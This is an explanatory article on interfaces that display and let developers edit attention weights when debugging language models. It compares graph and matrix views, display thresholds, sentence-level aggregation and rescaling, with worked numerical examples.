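# Visual interfaces for viewing and editing attention weights to debug neural models

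## Attention weights and the debugging loop

Visual interfaces for attention weights are tools for debugging neural networks that process language. For a given input, they show how heavily the network relies on each word when processing the others. Some also let a developer change these weights and run the network again. People use them when a model makes a mistake, such as a mistranslation, and it isn't clear from the output where in the network the mistake arose. Most of the editable tools date from 2017 to 2021 and were designed for models that are tiny by present standards.

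### From scores to weights

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector (a list of numbers). Attention updates the vector at one position with information from other positions. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) added attention to a translation network because earlier networks encoded the whole source sentence in a single fixed-length vector, and their translations got much worse as sentences grew longer. The new network kept one vector per source word and computed a new weighted average of these vectors for each word of the translation.

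To form that average, the network first scores the attending token against every token it might draw on. A function called the softmax turns those scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The network then multiplies each token's vector by its weight, adds up the results and passes the sum on. Bahdanau and colleagues used a small neural network to compute the scores. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, used plain multiplication. Each token in a transformer has a query vector for when it attends, a key vector for when other tokens attend to it, and a value vector, which is the content it passes along. For token i attending to token j:

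$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_k \exp(s_{ik})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_j w_{ij} v_j$$

Here s is the score, w the attention weight, o the output, and d the number of entries in each query and key vector. Vectors with more entries tend to give larger dot products. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large dot products push the softmax to extremes where its output barely changes with its input, which slows training, so they divided the dot products by √d.

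Take the text "the dog barked" and compute the row for "barked", with made-up vectors of length 4, so that √d is 2:

| Token drawn on | q · k | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | (1, 1) |
| dog | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | (1, 0) |
| barked | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | (0, 1) |

The exponentials add up to 11.107, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The output for "barked" is 0.090 × (1, 1) + 0.665 × (1, 0) + 0.245 × (0, 1), or (0.755, 0.335). Repeating the computation for "the" and "dog" fills a three-by-three grid called the attention map. When engineers say that "barked" attends to "dog", they mean only that the weight in the cell for that pair is high.

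Scores of 10, 12 and 11 would have given the same row, because only the gaps between scores count. A weight is therefore a share of a fixed total and doesn't measure how well two tokens match. Even when a token has no good match, its weights must still add up to 1. In *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, Vig (2019) shows maps from GPT-2, an early OpenAI text generator, in which much of the attention goes to the first token of the text. Vig interprets this as probably "null attention", meaning that the first token receives weight when there is no better place for it.

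Each row of attention weights must sum to 1, so editing one weight changes the others in its row. Suppose a developer wants "barked" to ignore "dog" and sets that weight to 0. The other two weights now sum to 0.335, and dividing both by 0.335 brings the total back to 1. This raises "The" to 0.269 and "barked" to 0.731, about triple their original values, and the output moves from (0.755, 0.335) to (0.269, 1.000). *NLIZE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2019), an editing tool for sentence-comparison models, rescales rows this way automatically. If the model's answer changes after an edit, the weights that rose may have as much to do with it as the weight that fell.

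### Two sequences, one sequence, and two meanings of "asymmetric"

In translation, the attending tokens belong to the new sentence and the tokens they draw on belong to the source sentence. Similarly, in a model that compares two sentences, each word of one sentence spreads its weight over the words of the other. In self-attention, as in the example of "the dog barked", both sides of the map are the same text. In the original transformer, the encoder and decoder each apply self-attention to their own text, and the decoder also attends to the encoder's output.

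A transformer is a stack of layers, each with several attention heads that run in parallel and produce their own attention maps. Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads, with six layers in the encoder and six in the decoder. Vig points out that BERT-Large, a 2018 model that processes text but does not generate it, has 24 layers of 16 heads and so produces 384 attention maps for a single input.

Writers on these tools use "asymmetric" to mean that the two texts being matched differ in length. *Visual Interrogation of Attention-Based Models for Natural Language Inference and Machine Comprehension* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2018) applies the word to reading-comprehension models, which match a short question against a whole paragraph. Their attention maps are hard to display because a map with few rows and hundreds of columns fits badly on a screen.

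Attention can also be lopsided in direction, regardless of length: A may attend strongly to B while B hardly attends to A. In a transformer this follows partly from the use of separate query and key vectors, but row normalisation is enough to produce it even when both directions share one set of scores. *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) describes a model that shares scores in this way. Suppose one sentence contains "dog" and "puppy" and the other contains "animal" and "ball". "Animal" scores 2 with both "dog" and "puppy", while "ball" scores 0 with both. "Dog" then gives "animal" a weight of 0.88, but "animal" gives "dog" only 0.50 because "puppy" has the same score, even though the score for "dog" and "animal" is 2 in both directions.

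Text generators such as GPT-2 let a token attend only to itself and earlier tokens, a limit BERT does not have. Vaswani and colleagues enforced this rule by setting the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of exactly 0. Nearly half of a generator's attention map is therefore always zero, and those zeros carry no information about the words.

### The task behind many of the examples

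Much of the early work on editing attention concerns natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral towards the second (the hypothesis). For *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) collected about 570,000 such pairs by showing workers the caption of a photograph and asking for three new captions, one for each label. Given "Two dogs are running through a field", "There are animals outdoors" is definitely true (entailment), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" might be true (neutral), and "The pets are sitting on a couch" is definitely false (contradiction).

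This definition of neutral is more exact than the one in the NLIZE paper, which describes neutral sentences as being about different or unrelated things. Liu and colleagues label the closely related pair "A boy ate an apple" and "A boy ate a Fuji apple" neutral, because the premise doesn't specify the variety of apple. If the two sentences are swapped, the label becomes entailment. Contradiction depends on assuming that both sentences describe the same scene. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" rules out "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both refer to the same boat, and Bowman and colleagues used photo captions largely so that both sentences would describe one scene.

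People also often disagree about the labels used to judge such a model. Bowman and colleagues had five people judge each of roughly a tenth of the pairs, and all five agreed on 58% of them. Agreement was weakest for the neutral label, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.60, compared with 0.77 for contradiction (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Some apparent model errors on neutral pairs will be disagreements among readers, so it makes sense to reread the pair before inspecting the network.

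The task suits a visual tool because the sentences are short. Premises average 14.1 tokens and hypotheses 8.3, so a typical attention map has around 120 cells, few enough to take in at a glance.

### Encoder, attention, classifier

Liu and colleagues built their 2018 library on the observation that many language models of the time shared three stages. An encoder turns words into vectors, an attention stage matches words across the two texts, and a classifier turns the matched material into a prediction. The model of Parikh and colleagues, which researchers examined with both this library and NLIZE, is a very clear example. For each premise word, it averages the vectors of the hypothesis words, weighted by how much the premise word attends to each. A small network compares the premise word with that average and outputs a comparison vector. The model does the same from hypothesis to premise,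 sums the comparison vectors for each sentence, and feeds the two sums to a final network that outputs the three probabilities. The basic version has 382,000 parameters, not counting the word vectors, and classified 86.3% of the test pairs correctly.

This design is convenient for an attention editor because, at the comparison step, a premise word receives information about the hypothesis only through its row of attention weights. Editing that row changes all of that information. Transformers, by contrast, have dozens or hundreds of attention maps, and in each layer a residual connection carries every token's vector around the attention step unaltered. Information therefore has many other ways to reach the output after an edit to one map, so a result from the three-stage models does not automatically hold for transformers.

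Even in the small model, the fault may lie outside the attention stage. Given "A band playing with fans watching" and "A band watches the fans play", Parikh and colleagues' model predicts entailment, but the correct label is contradiction. The basic version does not use word order. Its attention map for this pair may well look correct, with "band" matched to "band" and "fans" to "fans", even though the prediction is wrong.

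### The loop

Liu and colleagues designed NLIZE over about seven months of weekly meetings with two language-processing researchers, and described how such experts tracked down errors. The experts started from a simple example, replaced a word or phrase, and checked whether the prediction changed. They also printed or plotted the attention values. After several variations, they had a guess about the cause, which led to another experiment. They had to run scripts by hand for each experiment, and the wait interrupted their reasoning.

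The interfaces keep this procedure and shorten the cycle. A developer views the attention map, forms a hypothesis (the model has matched the wrong pair of words, for example), perturbs something, reruns the model and compares the new result with the old one. Then the cycle starts again with a better hypothesis. In NLIZE the perturbation can go in at three places, and they answer different questions:

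- Changing the input shows how stable a prediction is. It also reruns every stage, so it is a poor guide to where the fault lies. And a synonym can shift the meaning of a sentence, in which case a new answer may be the right one.
- Changing the attention leaves the encoder's output alone and reruns only what comes after, which narrows the search.
- Changing the prediction means demanding a different label and letting an optimiser adjust the model's parameters until it gives that label. The developer then looks at which stages had to move.

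Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2018) demonstrate the debugging loop in *Seq2Seq-Vis*, a debugger for translation models, using a German sentence about streets growing dark. The model's English translation had left out the word "dark", so their analyst checked each stage in turn. The encoder's vector for the German "dunkel" resembled those of similar uses in the training data, and the decoder's state was compatible with "dark" as the next word. The attention map had a thick line to "dunkel" at the right position, and "dark" came very close behind "to" in the next-word predictions. The remaining stage was the search procedure, which keeps only a few of the most likely partial translations at each step and had never kept one containing "dark". When the analyst forced the word in, the model finished the sentence correctly. This was the tool-makers' own demonstration, not a test with outside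 users. Still, someone who had looked only at the attention map would have found nothing wrong and learned little about the error.

### Users and history

The usual division of users into architects, trainers and end users comes from *LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016), a viewer for an older type of network, and is based on meetings with a language-processing group and a computational biology group. Architects design new network structures or alter existing ones, and want to know what each variant has learned. Trainers, such as bioinformaticians, take a known structure and train it on data from a field they know well. End users apply a finished model to new data and mainly want to locate the problem when something goes wrong. "End user" here means a data scientist or product engineer, not a member of the public. Strobelt and colleagues built LSTMVis for architects and trainers,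 and Seq2Seq-Vis likewise assumes a developer with at least a conceptual grasp of the model. Under this division, architects overwrite attention weights, while trainers are more likely to change the words of the source or target sentence.

The history starts with four greyscale grids printed by Bahdanau and colleagues, with one row per French word and one column per English word, in which a reader could see "zone" line up with "Area" across two intervening words. Lee, Shin and Kim (2017), in *Interactive Visualization and Manipulation of Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, let users replace a translation model's attention weights with their own numbers, and the model then recomputed the next word. NLIZE, Seq2Seq-Vis and a 2018 library by Liu and colleagues followed within about a year. Transformer viewers developed over the same period, beginning with a multi-head display written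 in 2017 by Llion Jones, who co-wrote the transformer paper. Vig extended it to BERT and GPT-2 in 2019 and left the editing of attention to future work. *AttentionViz* (2023) shows all 144 heads of a 12-layer model on one screen. Editing has continued. According to the survey *Interpretation Meets Safety* (2025), many tools let users change "tokens or attention weights" and watch the effect, although the wording doesn't make clear how many can edit the weights. *InTraVisTo* (2025) lets users manipulate large language models in real time without programming, but its main displays show decoded internal vectors and the flow of information between components. This shift away from displaying attention weights is consistent with a concern repeated in the survey *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), that the weights alone can be a problematic guide to why a model answered as it did.

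## Choosing between a graph and a matrix for one attention map

Most tools draw an attention map as either a graph or a matrix. A graph view writes the two token sequences as parallel lists and joins them with lines, while a matrix view gives every pair of tokens a coloured cell in a grid. Both contain the same weights, but some questions are quicker to answer with one than the other, and tool builders disagree about which works better for long sentences.

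### What each view draws

In a graph view, each line joins a token to one it attends to, and the line's appearance shows the weight, so the strongest link is easy to spot. NLIZE varies the thickness, *AttentionViz* the opacity, and Lee and colleagues' translation tool the shade of red. If the thickest possible line were 10 pixels wide, "barked" in the earlier example, "the dog barked", would have a line of nearly 7 pixels to "dog", one of about 2.5 pixels to itself and one of less than a pixel to "the".

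NLIZE also shades each word's box by the total weight of the lines that touch it. This total is always 1 for the attending words, so their boxes all get the same shade. The shading is useful for the words they attend to, because it shows which ones receive the most weight overall. With a matrix, a reader would have to add up each column by eye.

A matrix view has one row per attending token and one column per token it can attend to. Nothing overlaps, and a weight of 0.05 gets as much space as a weight of 0.9. To find everything one word attends to, the reader looks along its row. In a graph view, that word's lines cross those of other words, and the reader may have to point at the word to pick them out, as AttentionViz allows. Exact values are hard to read from either view because colour and line thickness show them only roughly. Lee and colleagues shade each cell of their table green and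 also print the number in it. Numbers are much harder to fit onto the lines of a graph, especially where ten lines meet at one word.

The main drawback of a matrix is that its word labels are at the edges, far from most of the cells. Liu and colleagues note that matching a dark cell to its two words can take extra effort. A graph view instead draws a line directly between the two words.

Overall patterns appear in both views, in different shapes. Abdelaal, Schiele and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative Evaluation of Bipartite, Node-Link, and Matrix-Based Network Representations*, set out the correspondences for networks in general, and they translate easily to attention:

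| What the tokens do | Graph view | Matrix view |
|---|---|---|
| Each attends to its neighbour | Parallel lines | A diagonal of cells |
| All attend to the same token | A fan | A filled column |
| Each group attends within itself | Hourglass shapes | Square blocks along the diagonal |

When GPT-2 puts much of its attention on the first token, the attention map would appear as a fan of lines in a graph and a dark first column in a matrix.

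### Long sentences or many strong weights

Lee and colleagues wrote that their table gives more detail, while their graph is more concise and "therefore better for long sentences". AttentionViz's designers also considered a heatmap but chose a graph because it seemed likely to be more readable for longer sentences. According to Liu and colleagues, a graph brings out the dominant alignments, but it gets cluttered if many weights are high, and its lines cross in confusing ways if the two sentences have very different structures. A matrix avoids both problems, but it takes up more room and makes the dominant alignments harder to spot. These are all designers' judgements, and none of the three groups reports a test comparing how readers used the two views.

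The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different quantities. Sentence length mainly affects the size of the drawing. Doubling the length of both sentences doubles the height of a graph view, because its lists run side by side, but quadruples the area of a matrix, because its axes are at right angles. Abdelaal and colleagues write that, for networks, parallel lists handle a growing number of nodes better than a matrix does, but handle a growing number of links worst of the layouts they compared, because all the links have to fit in the strip between the lists.

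The number of lines that stand out in a graph depends on how the model divides its weights. Each token's weights sum to 1, so no token can have more than five weights of 0.2 or above. If every word in a 40-word sentence puts 0.9 of its attention on one other word, the graph has 40 strong lines and the rest are too faint to matter. If every word in a ten-word sentence spreads its attention evenly over all ten, the graph has 100 lines of equal strength. The longer sentence has the more readable graph, but its matrix has 1,600 cells, nearly all of them blank.

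This arithmetic suggests that clutter depends more on the number of sizeable weights than on length. AttentionViz offers some support. Its designers tried drawing every weight for image models, which treat small patches of a picture as tokens, and the results were often "overcrowded, inscrutable". The smaller of their two image models has about 50 tokens per picture, no more than a long sentence, but drawing one map in full takes 2,500 lines.

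Two lines also cross whenever the words they connect come in opposite orders at the two ends. If a ten-word sentence has a word-for-word translation in the same order, no lines cross. If the order is completely reversed, every line crosses every other, which makes 45 crossings (10 × 9 / 2), even though the model has matched every word correctly. In a matrix, both maps are clean diagonals, running in opposite directions.

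Strobelt and colleagues show a milder and more realistic case, a German-to-English translation in which the attention for "he" goes to the German "er" and also to several later words, including the distant verb "gesprochen" ("spoken"). They attribute this to the model already looking ahead to the next word it must produce. The translation is good, but in the drawing a long line cuts across the lines of the words in between, and a developer who expects neat alignment could easily mistake it for a fault.

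For sentences of ordinary length, word count is a weak reason to prefer a graph or a matrix. Better criteria are whether each word has one or two clear matches and whether these come in roughly the same order on both sides. Neither view works for whole paragraphs.

### What a display threshold hides

Tools keep graph views readable by leaving out weak lines, and the same attention can look very different depending on the rule they use. The table below shows how many lines remain under four rules for three possible rows of weights over ten source words.

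| Weights in the row | Keep weights of 0.2 or more | Keep the two largest | Drop the weakest quarter of the links | Drop the weakest links, up to a quarter of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 0.9, nine of about 0.011 | 1 | 2 | 8 | 1 |
| Two of 0.3, eight of 0.05 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Ten of 0.1 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 8 |

A fixed threshold of 0.2 works well for the first row but badly for the last, where the model takes an even average of all ten source words. Each weight is only 0.1, so the graph shows no lines for that word, and the word appears to draw on nothing. This is a serious omission for debugging, because attention spread over the whole sentence can mean that the model has failed to find a match.

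Spread-out rows occur in practice. Lee and colleagues' English–Korean model was translating "As a bass player, he is known for his highly distinctive tone and phrasing", which could begin with either "bass" or "he" in Korean. Before producing the first Korean word, the model gave "bass" a weight of 0.14 and "he" 0.07. A threshold of 0.2 would remove both lines, and with them the evidence that the model's attention was split between two valid openings. Lee and colleagues describe both weights as high, although an even split across the 14 words would give each about 0.07.

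A fixed threshold also becomes stricter as the input gets longer, because the even share shrinks. One of AttentionViz's image displays draws only weights above 0.1. With 50 tokens the even share is 0.02, so a weight must exceed five times that share to appear. With the 197 tokens of the larger image model, it must exceed about 20 times the even share.

AttentionViz uses another rule when it draws attention lines over its scatterplots of tokens. It keeps only the two largest weights for each token, so no token loses all its lines. But if ten weights are equal or nearly so, showing only two makes it look as if the model gives those two much more weight than the rest.

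Seq2Seq-Vis prunes links separately for each output word. Strobelt and colleagues say they exclude those in the "lower quartile of the attention probability distribution". This most naturally means dropping the weakest quarter of the links, as in the fourth column of the table. An evenly spread row then stays visible, but the view gets only a little clearer, because a 30-word source sentence still leaves 22 or 23 lines for each output word. Most of the reduction in clutter comes from line thickness, since a weight of 0.011 produces a barely noticeable line. The phrase could also mean dropping the weakest links until they account for a quarter of the row's weight, as in the last column. That rule would be the most informative of the four, because the number of lines rises as the attention spreads out.

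Hiding a token can mislead in the opposite direction. AttentionViz lets users hide tokens that draw a lot of attention, such as the first token in GPT-2, and then rescales the remaining lines. Suppose a word's attention weights are 0.9 on the first token, 0.06 on a noun and 0.04 on everything else. Hiding the first token raises the noun's displayed weight to 0.6, so its line looks dominant, although its actual weight is still 0.06. The option helps users find faint patterns, but they should check the original value before editing a weight.

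A matrix needs a threshold less than a graph does. Ten weights of 0.1 appear as an evenly tinted row, which a reader can tell apart from a row with one dark cell. The tint may be faint if the colour scale runs to 1, but the row is still drawn.

### Experiments on reading graphs and matrices

Researchers who study network drawings have compared how well people read similar views. Most of their experiments concern node-link diagrams, which draw each item once, as a dot placed anywhere on the page, and join related items with lines. The matrices in these studies are adjacency matrices, in which a filled cell means that two items are linked. Neither view is quite the same as an attention display, but the results give some idea of when lines or cells are easier to read.

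*A Comparison of the Readability of Graphs Using Node-Link and Matrix-Based Representations* (Ghoniem, Fekete and Castagliola, 2004) reports the experiment that later work usually starts from. The researchers generated random networks of 20, 50 and 100 nodes at three densities and set seven tasks, including finding a node by name, the node with the most links, a link between two nodes and a common neighbour. According to Fekete's summary in a 2014 keynote talk, node-link diagrams were preferable for small, sparse networks of 20 nodes, while matrices were more readable for dense networks and for those with more than 20 nodes, on every task except following a path.

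The exception for paths hardly matters for a single attention map, because each link runs directly from an attending token to a token it draws on. Longer paths arise when information passes through several layers, but a drawing of one map doesn't show them.

*Revisited Experimental Comparison of Node-Link and Matrix Representations* (Okoe, Jianu and Kobourov, 2017) reported a different result with a larger and much sparser network of 258 cooking ingredients, with 1,090 links between ingredients that often appear together in recipes. The 14 tasks were divided into five groups, and each of the 557 people recruited online did one group with one of the two views, so each combination had roughly 50 people. Both views were interactive, and most tasks had a time limit of 10 to 60 seconds.

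Node-link users did better on most questions about connections, such as selecting all the neighbours of a node or deciding whether a marked node had a link to a named one. These tasks are close to finding what a word attends to and checking whether it attends to one particular word. Matrix users did better at estimating the number of clusters. They also did better at finding the common neighbours of two nodes, probably because they could compare two rows column by column. Okoe and colleagues hypothesize, but did not test, that matrix users lost time tracing from a label to a cell and then to another label, whereas node-link users could follow a line from one node to the next.

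Density probably accounts for much of the difference between the two experiments. Okoe and colleagues measured density as the number of links divided by the square of the number of nodes. Their network had a density of 0.016, far sparser than the random networks of Ghoniem and colleagues. An attention map can be dense or sparse depending on the display threshold. An average pair from the inference dataset described earlier has about 22 tokens, which is right at the size where node-link diagrams lost their advantage in the 2004 experiment. It has about 117 weights from premise to hypothesis. Drawing them all gives a density of about 0.23, while drawing one strong link per premise word gives about 0.03. By raising the threshold, a developer could therefore move the same sentence pair from conditions that suit a matrix to conditions that suit a node-link diagram.

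Of the experiments, the one by Abdelaal and colleagues is the most relevant to attention displays because it tested the two-list layout. They put every node in both lists, with links running from left to right, as a graph view of self-attention puts the same tokens on both sides. Each of 150 people recruited online used one of three layouts, shown as still images. The first three tasks used networks of about 500 nodes, and the last used networks of 50. The figures are mean accuracy, where 1 is perfect.

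| Task | Matrix | Two lists | Node-link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a network to one of four types | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.54 |
| Count the clusters | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.81 |
| Pick the network with more links | 0.90 | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Say whether a marked node has more incoming or outgoing links | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.72 |

People did better with the matrix than with the two lists on the first three tasks, and equally well on the fourth. There was also no reliable difference when they had to match a 20-node network to its node-link diagram. The matrix therefore seems the safer choice for seeing the general pattern of a large attention map, though the two lists were nearly as good for telling types of network apart.

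The experiment also gives some information about clutter, since the number of nodes stayed about the same while the number of links per node went from 1 to 32. When people had to pick the network with more links, the two-list layout did worse than the other layouts on the densest networks. This fits the claim that the number of links causes trouble even when length doesn't change. But people found clusters harder to count in sparse networks in every layout, and low density hurt the matrix and the two-list layout more than the node-link diagram. Strict pruning could likewise make it harder to see that a group of words all attend to each other.

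These results apply only partly to attention maps. In the experiments by Okoe and colleagues and by Abdelaal and colleagues, readers judged whether links existed and how many there were, but not how strong they were. The experiments therefore didn't test finding the strongest link or reading an exact value, two of the main things people want from an attention map. Okoe and colleagues mention an earlier study by Alper and colleagues, in which matrices outperformed node-link diagrams for comparing weighted networks. Matrices may therefore also be better for comparing an attention map before and after an edit, but the node-link diagrams in that study weren't laid out as two fixed lists of words.

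The order of the nodes also differs. Abdelaal and colleagues sorted both the matrix and the two lists so that nodes with similar links sat together, which makes clusters much easier to see. An attention display normally keeps the words in reading order, because a shuffled sentence is hard to read, so related words may be scattered. But reading order, which these networks lack, means that a diagonal in a translation map shows that the two sentences follow the same order.

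The readers differed too, since most were crowd workers looking at abstract networks, whereas a developer knows the sentence and often has a particular pair of words in mind. Someone checking whether "green" attends to the other "green" can go straight to that link without judging the whole drawing. The experiments are therefore a better guide to scanning an unfamiliar map than to checking one pair of words.

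### Showing both views

Several tools avoid the choice by showing the two views side by side. In NLIZE, pointing at a link in one view also highlights it in the other, which makes up for the main weakness of each. A reader who spots a dark cell in the matrix can see which two words it joins without tracing to the edges, and a reader who can't follow a line through a tangle of crossings can find its cell. Most of the five language-processing students who tried NLIZE found this linked highlighting useful. In Seq2Seq-Vis, hovering over an item turns related items red in every view, so a developer can also move from a word in the attention graph to its place among the model's internal vectors.

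The matrix in NLIZE also helps with editing. Every weight has its own cell, so a user can click on any weight and change it, even one near zero. In a graph, the line for a weight near zero can be too thin to see and hard to click on, yet a developer may well want to raise that weight.

*How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) pairs the views for a vision transformer that classifies images. The model in its main examples cuts each picture into 14 × 14 patches, with one token for each patch. An extra token, called CLS, gathers information from the patches and supplies the final classification. This makes 197 tokens and 38,809 weights in every attention map, about 330 times as many weights as for an average inference pair.

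Li and colleagues' two-axis view is a graph view turned on its side, with the attending tokens along the top and the tokens they attend to along the bottom. A heatmap beside it shows the same attention map. Both use blue for weights that involve CLS and orange for weights between patches. At this size each weight gets a single pixel of the heatmap, so the row and column for CLS would be barely visible if they hadn't been widened to 10 pixels.

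Li and colleagues kept both the heatmap and the two-axis view because they found each better for different tasks. The heatmap shows the overall pattern more intuitively. For example, in one head every patch attends strongly to itself, which appears as a clear diagonal. The two-axis view is better for seeing how CLS relates to the patches and for picking out a single token. They also tried drawing arrows over the heatmap and placing pieces of the picture inside it, but neither worked well with so many tokens.

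Pointing at a token in the heatmap also updates a mask over the original picture, so that the patches the token attends to show through most clearly. In a photograph of a macaw, for example, the heatmap row for CLS had four bright regions. Because the heatmap flattens the picture into one long list of patches, it couldn't show what those regions were. When the user pointed at CLS, the mask showed that they covered the blue parts of the bird's wings. The picture identifies the tokens here, as the words do in a text display. Without it, the developer would have to work out where each numbered patch belongs.

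The tool has a histogram of all the weights in the map, and users drag a bar across it to set the threshold. The bar is easier to set sensibly than a fixed cut-off such as 0.2, because users can see how many weights lie on either side of it. In Li and colleagues' example, only the top 1% of lines remain, which is about 388 lines, or two per token on average. But the threshold covers the whole map, so a few tokens with concentrated attention can take up most of the lines, and a token that spreads its attention evenly may get none. The same filter also blanks out cells in the heatmap, so both views can hide spread-out attention until the user lowers the threshold.

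## Showing long texts and sequences of unequal length

In a reading-comprehension model, an 8-word question and a 120-word paragraph produce an attention matrix of 960 cells, 15 times as wide as it is high. With columns 20 pixels wide, barely enough for slanted word labels, the matrix would be 2,400 pixels across. A graph view also gets cluttered, because up to 120 lines meet at each question word.

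A hierarchical view shows less at once. For a paragraph of six 20-word sentences, the display first draws one coloured bar per sentence, and clicking a bar opens an 8 by 20 matrix for that sentence. If the first bar the reader opens is the right one, they look at 6 bars and then 160 cells. Opening all six bars shows them the full 960 cells, one sentence at a time.

### The zoomable view for BiDAF

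Liu and colleagues included a view of this kind in their 2018 library and demonstrated it on BiDAF, a reading-comprehension model with about 2.6 million parameters. Seo, Kembhavi and colleagues trained and tested BiDAF on questions about paragraphs from Wikipedia articles, where each answer is a stretch of the paragraph (*Bi-Directional Attention Flow for Machine Comprehension*, 2016). For each word in the paragraph, the model outputs the probability that the answer starts there and the probability that it ends there.

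In the zoomable view, each sentence is a bar with one block per word, coloured from yellow through green to blue. When the user clicks a bar, the matrix for that sentence and the question opens in another panel. Two more sets of bars, coloured from white to red, show the start and end probabilities, so a developer can check whether the sentence that receives the most attention also contains the predicted answer.

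The bars and the matrix show different weights. BiDAF computes attention in both directions from a single table of scores, S, with a row for each paragraph word t and a column for each question word j. For attention from the paragraph to the question, it applies a softmax along each row, which gives every paragraph word its own set of weights over the question. The result, a, is a matrix. For attention from the question to the paragraph, it keeps only the highest score in each row and applies one softmax to those. That leaves a single weight per paragraph word, so the result, b, is a vector:

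$$a_{tj} = \frac{\exp(S_{tj})}{\sum_k \exp(S_{tk})}, \qquad b_t = \frac{\exp(\max_j S_{tj})}{\sum_u \exp(\max_j S_{uj})}$$

Here are made-up scores for the paragraph "The two rockets failed" and a question cut down to "many failures":

| Paragraph word | Score with "many" | Score with "failures" | Matrix row (a) | Highest score | Vector entry (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | −2 | −5 | 0.95, 0.05 | −2 | 0.004 |
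| two | 3 | 0 | 0.95, 0.05 | 3 | 0.662 |
| rockets | 1 | 1 | 0.50, 0.50 | 1 | 0.090 |
| failed | 0 | 2 | 0.12, 0.88 | 2 | 0.244 |

"The" and "two" have identical rows in the matrix because both score 3 points higher with "many" than with "failures". In the vector, "two" has about 150 times the weight of "the". The vector shows which paragraph words match the question best, but not which question word they match. The matrix shows which question word each paragraph word matches best, even when the paragraph word is irrelevant to the question. Each row of the matrix sums to 1, so the cells for a sentence add up to the number of words in it. The matrix is therefore useless for colouring the bars, and Liu and colleagues use the vector.

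Their example is a passage about the Falcon 9 rocket and a question beginning "how many". In the sentence with the answer, "Two" aligned well with "many", as it should. The "9" in "Falcon 9" also aligned with "many", and Liu and colleagues warned that this could cause problems. As the table shows, a dark cell for "9" would only mean that "9" draws more on "many" than on the other question words. To see whether the model came close to choosing "9" over "Two", a developer would have to look at the block for "9" in the sentence bar and at the answer probabilities. The second most probable answer was "No", not "9". When Liu and colleagues deleted "partial" from the question, the model switched to "No", which was correct for the altered question.

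The bars also show the vector, the attention direction that matters less to the model's accuracy. Seo and colleagues tested versions of BiDAF with one direction missing. The full model answered 67.7% of the development questions exactly right, against 63.6% without the vector and 57.2% without the matrix. These were single runs, but the gap is large. A sentence with a pale bar can still affect the answer through the matrix, so a developer should open a few pale bars too.

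### Sum, mean or maximum

To give a whole sentence one colour, a tool has to reduce many weights to one number. Liu and colleagues describe their bars as showing aggregated attention but don't specify a formula. The choice can change which sentence looks most important. Take a 60-word paragraph with three sentences, whose weights add up to 1:

| Sentence | Words | Weights | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
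|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.06 each | 0.30 | 0.060 | 0.06 |
| B | 30 | 0.015 each | 0.45 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| C | 25 | One of 0.20, the rest about 0.002 | 0.25 | 0.010 | 0.20 |

B has the largest sum because it is long, although each of its words gets slightly less than an even share of the attention (1/60, or about 0.017). Dividing by length puts A first, with a mean four times B's. C comes last on both measures, despite containing by far the largest single weight. If a developer suspects that the model focused on one wrong word, such as a name or a number, the maximum is the best guide. The sum is better for seeing how the model divided its attention between the sentences.

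Recent papers use all three. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) plots the mean weight per token for each of several Wikipedia articles in one long input, and the article containing the answer tends to have a higher mean than the others. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) takes the maximum over the heads in a layer, rather than over the words in a sentence, and draws a link only if it exceeds 0.95.

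*Keep Images in Sight* (2026) sums the attention on a picture's tokens to study models that answer questions about pictures. The researchers put more and more text between the picture and the question, up to 32,768 tokens. The picture's share of the attention fell from 11.08% to 1.51% in one model and from 5.74% to 1.38% in another, and several models became much less accurate. But a sum over a fixed set of tokens tends to fall as the rest of the input grows. If a picture took up 500 of 1,000 tokens, evenly spread attention would give it 50%, and adding 32,768 tokens of text would cut that to 1.5%. According to the paper, the share measures how the model allocates attention, not whether it attends to the right evidence.

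In transformers, the first token often receives much of the attention, a problem that no choice of summary statistic solves. *Softplus Attention with Re-weighting Boosts Length Extrapolation in Large Language Models* (2025) shows this in all 12 heads of the last layer of a small GPT-2 model processing 1,024 tokens, and reports that the effect is stronger in longer sequences. If the first token has a weight of 0.6, its sentence will almost certainly have the largest sum, mean and maximum, and the brightest bar. A tool that shows sentence bars for transformers should probably leave this token out of the summary and display its weight separately.

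### How rescaling changes the colours

Liu and colleagues stretch the vector before colouring it, to make the differences between weights easier to see. They use min-max rescaling, which sets the lowest weight to 0, the highest to 1 and spaces the others in proportion:

$$w' = \frac{w - w_{\min}}{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}$$

Rescaling each paragraph's weights to run from 0 to 1 is useful because the weights in a 120-word paragraph average only 0.008, and most would otherwise look alike on a colour scale with that range. But it also hides how large the differences are. The lowest, a middling and the highest weight might be 0.0082, 0.0083 and 0.0085 in one paragraph, and 0.001, 0.1 and 0.3 in another. Both sets rescale to 0, 0.33 and 1, so they get the same three colours. A developer would see a strong preference for some words in the first paragraph, even though its weights are nearly equal.

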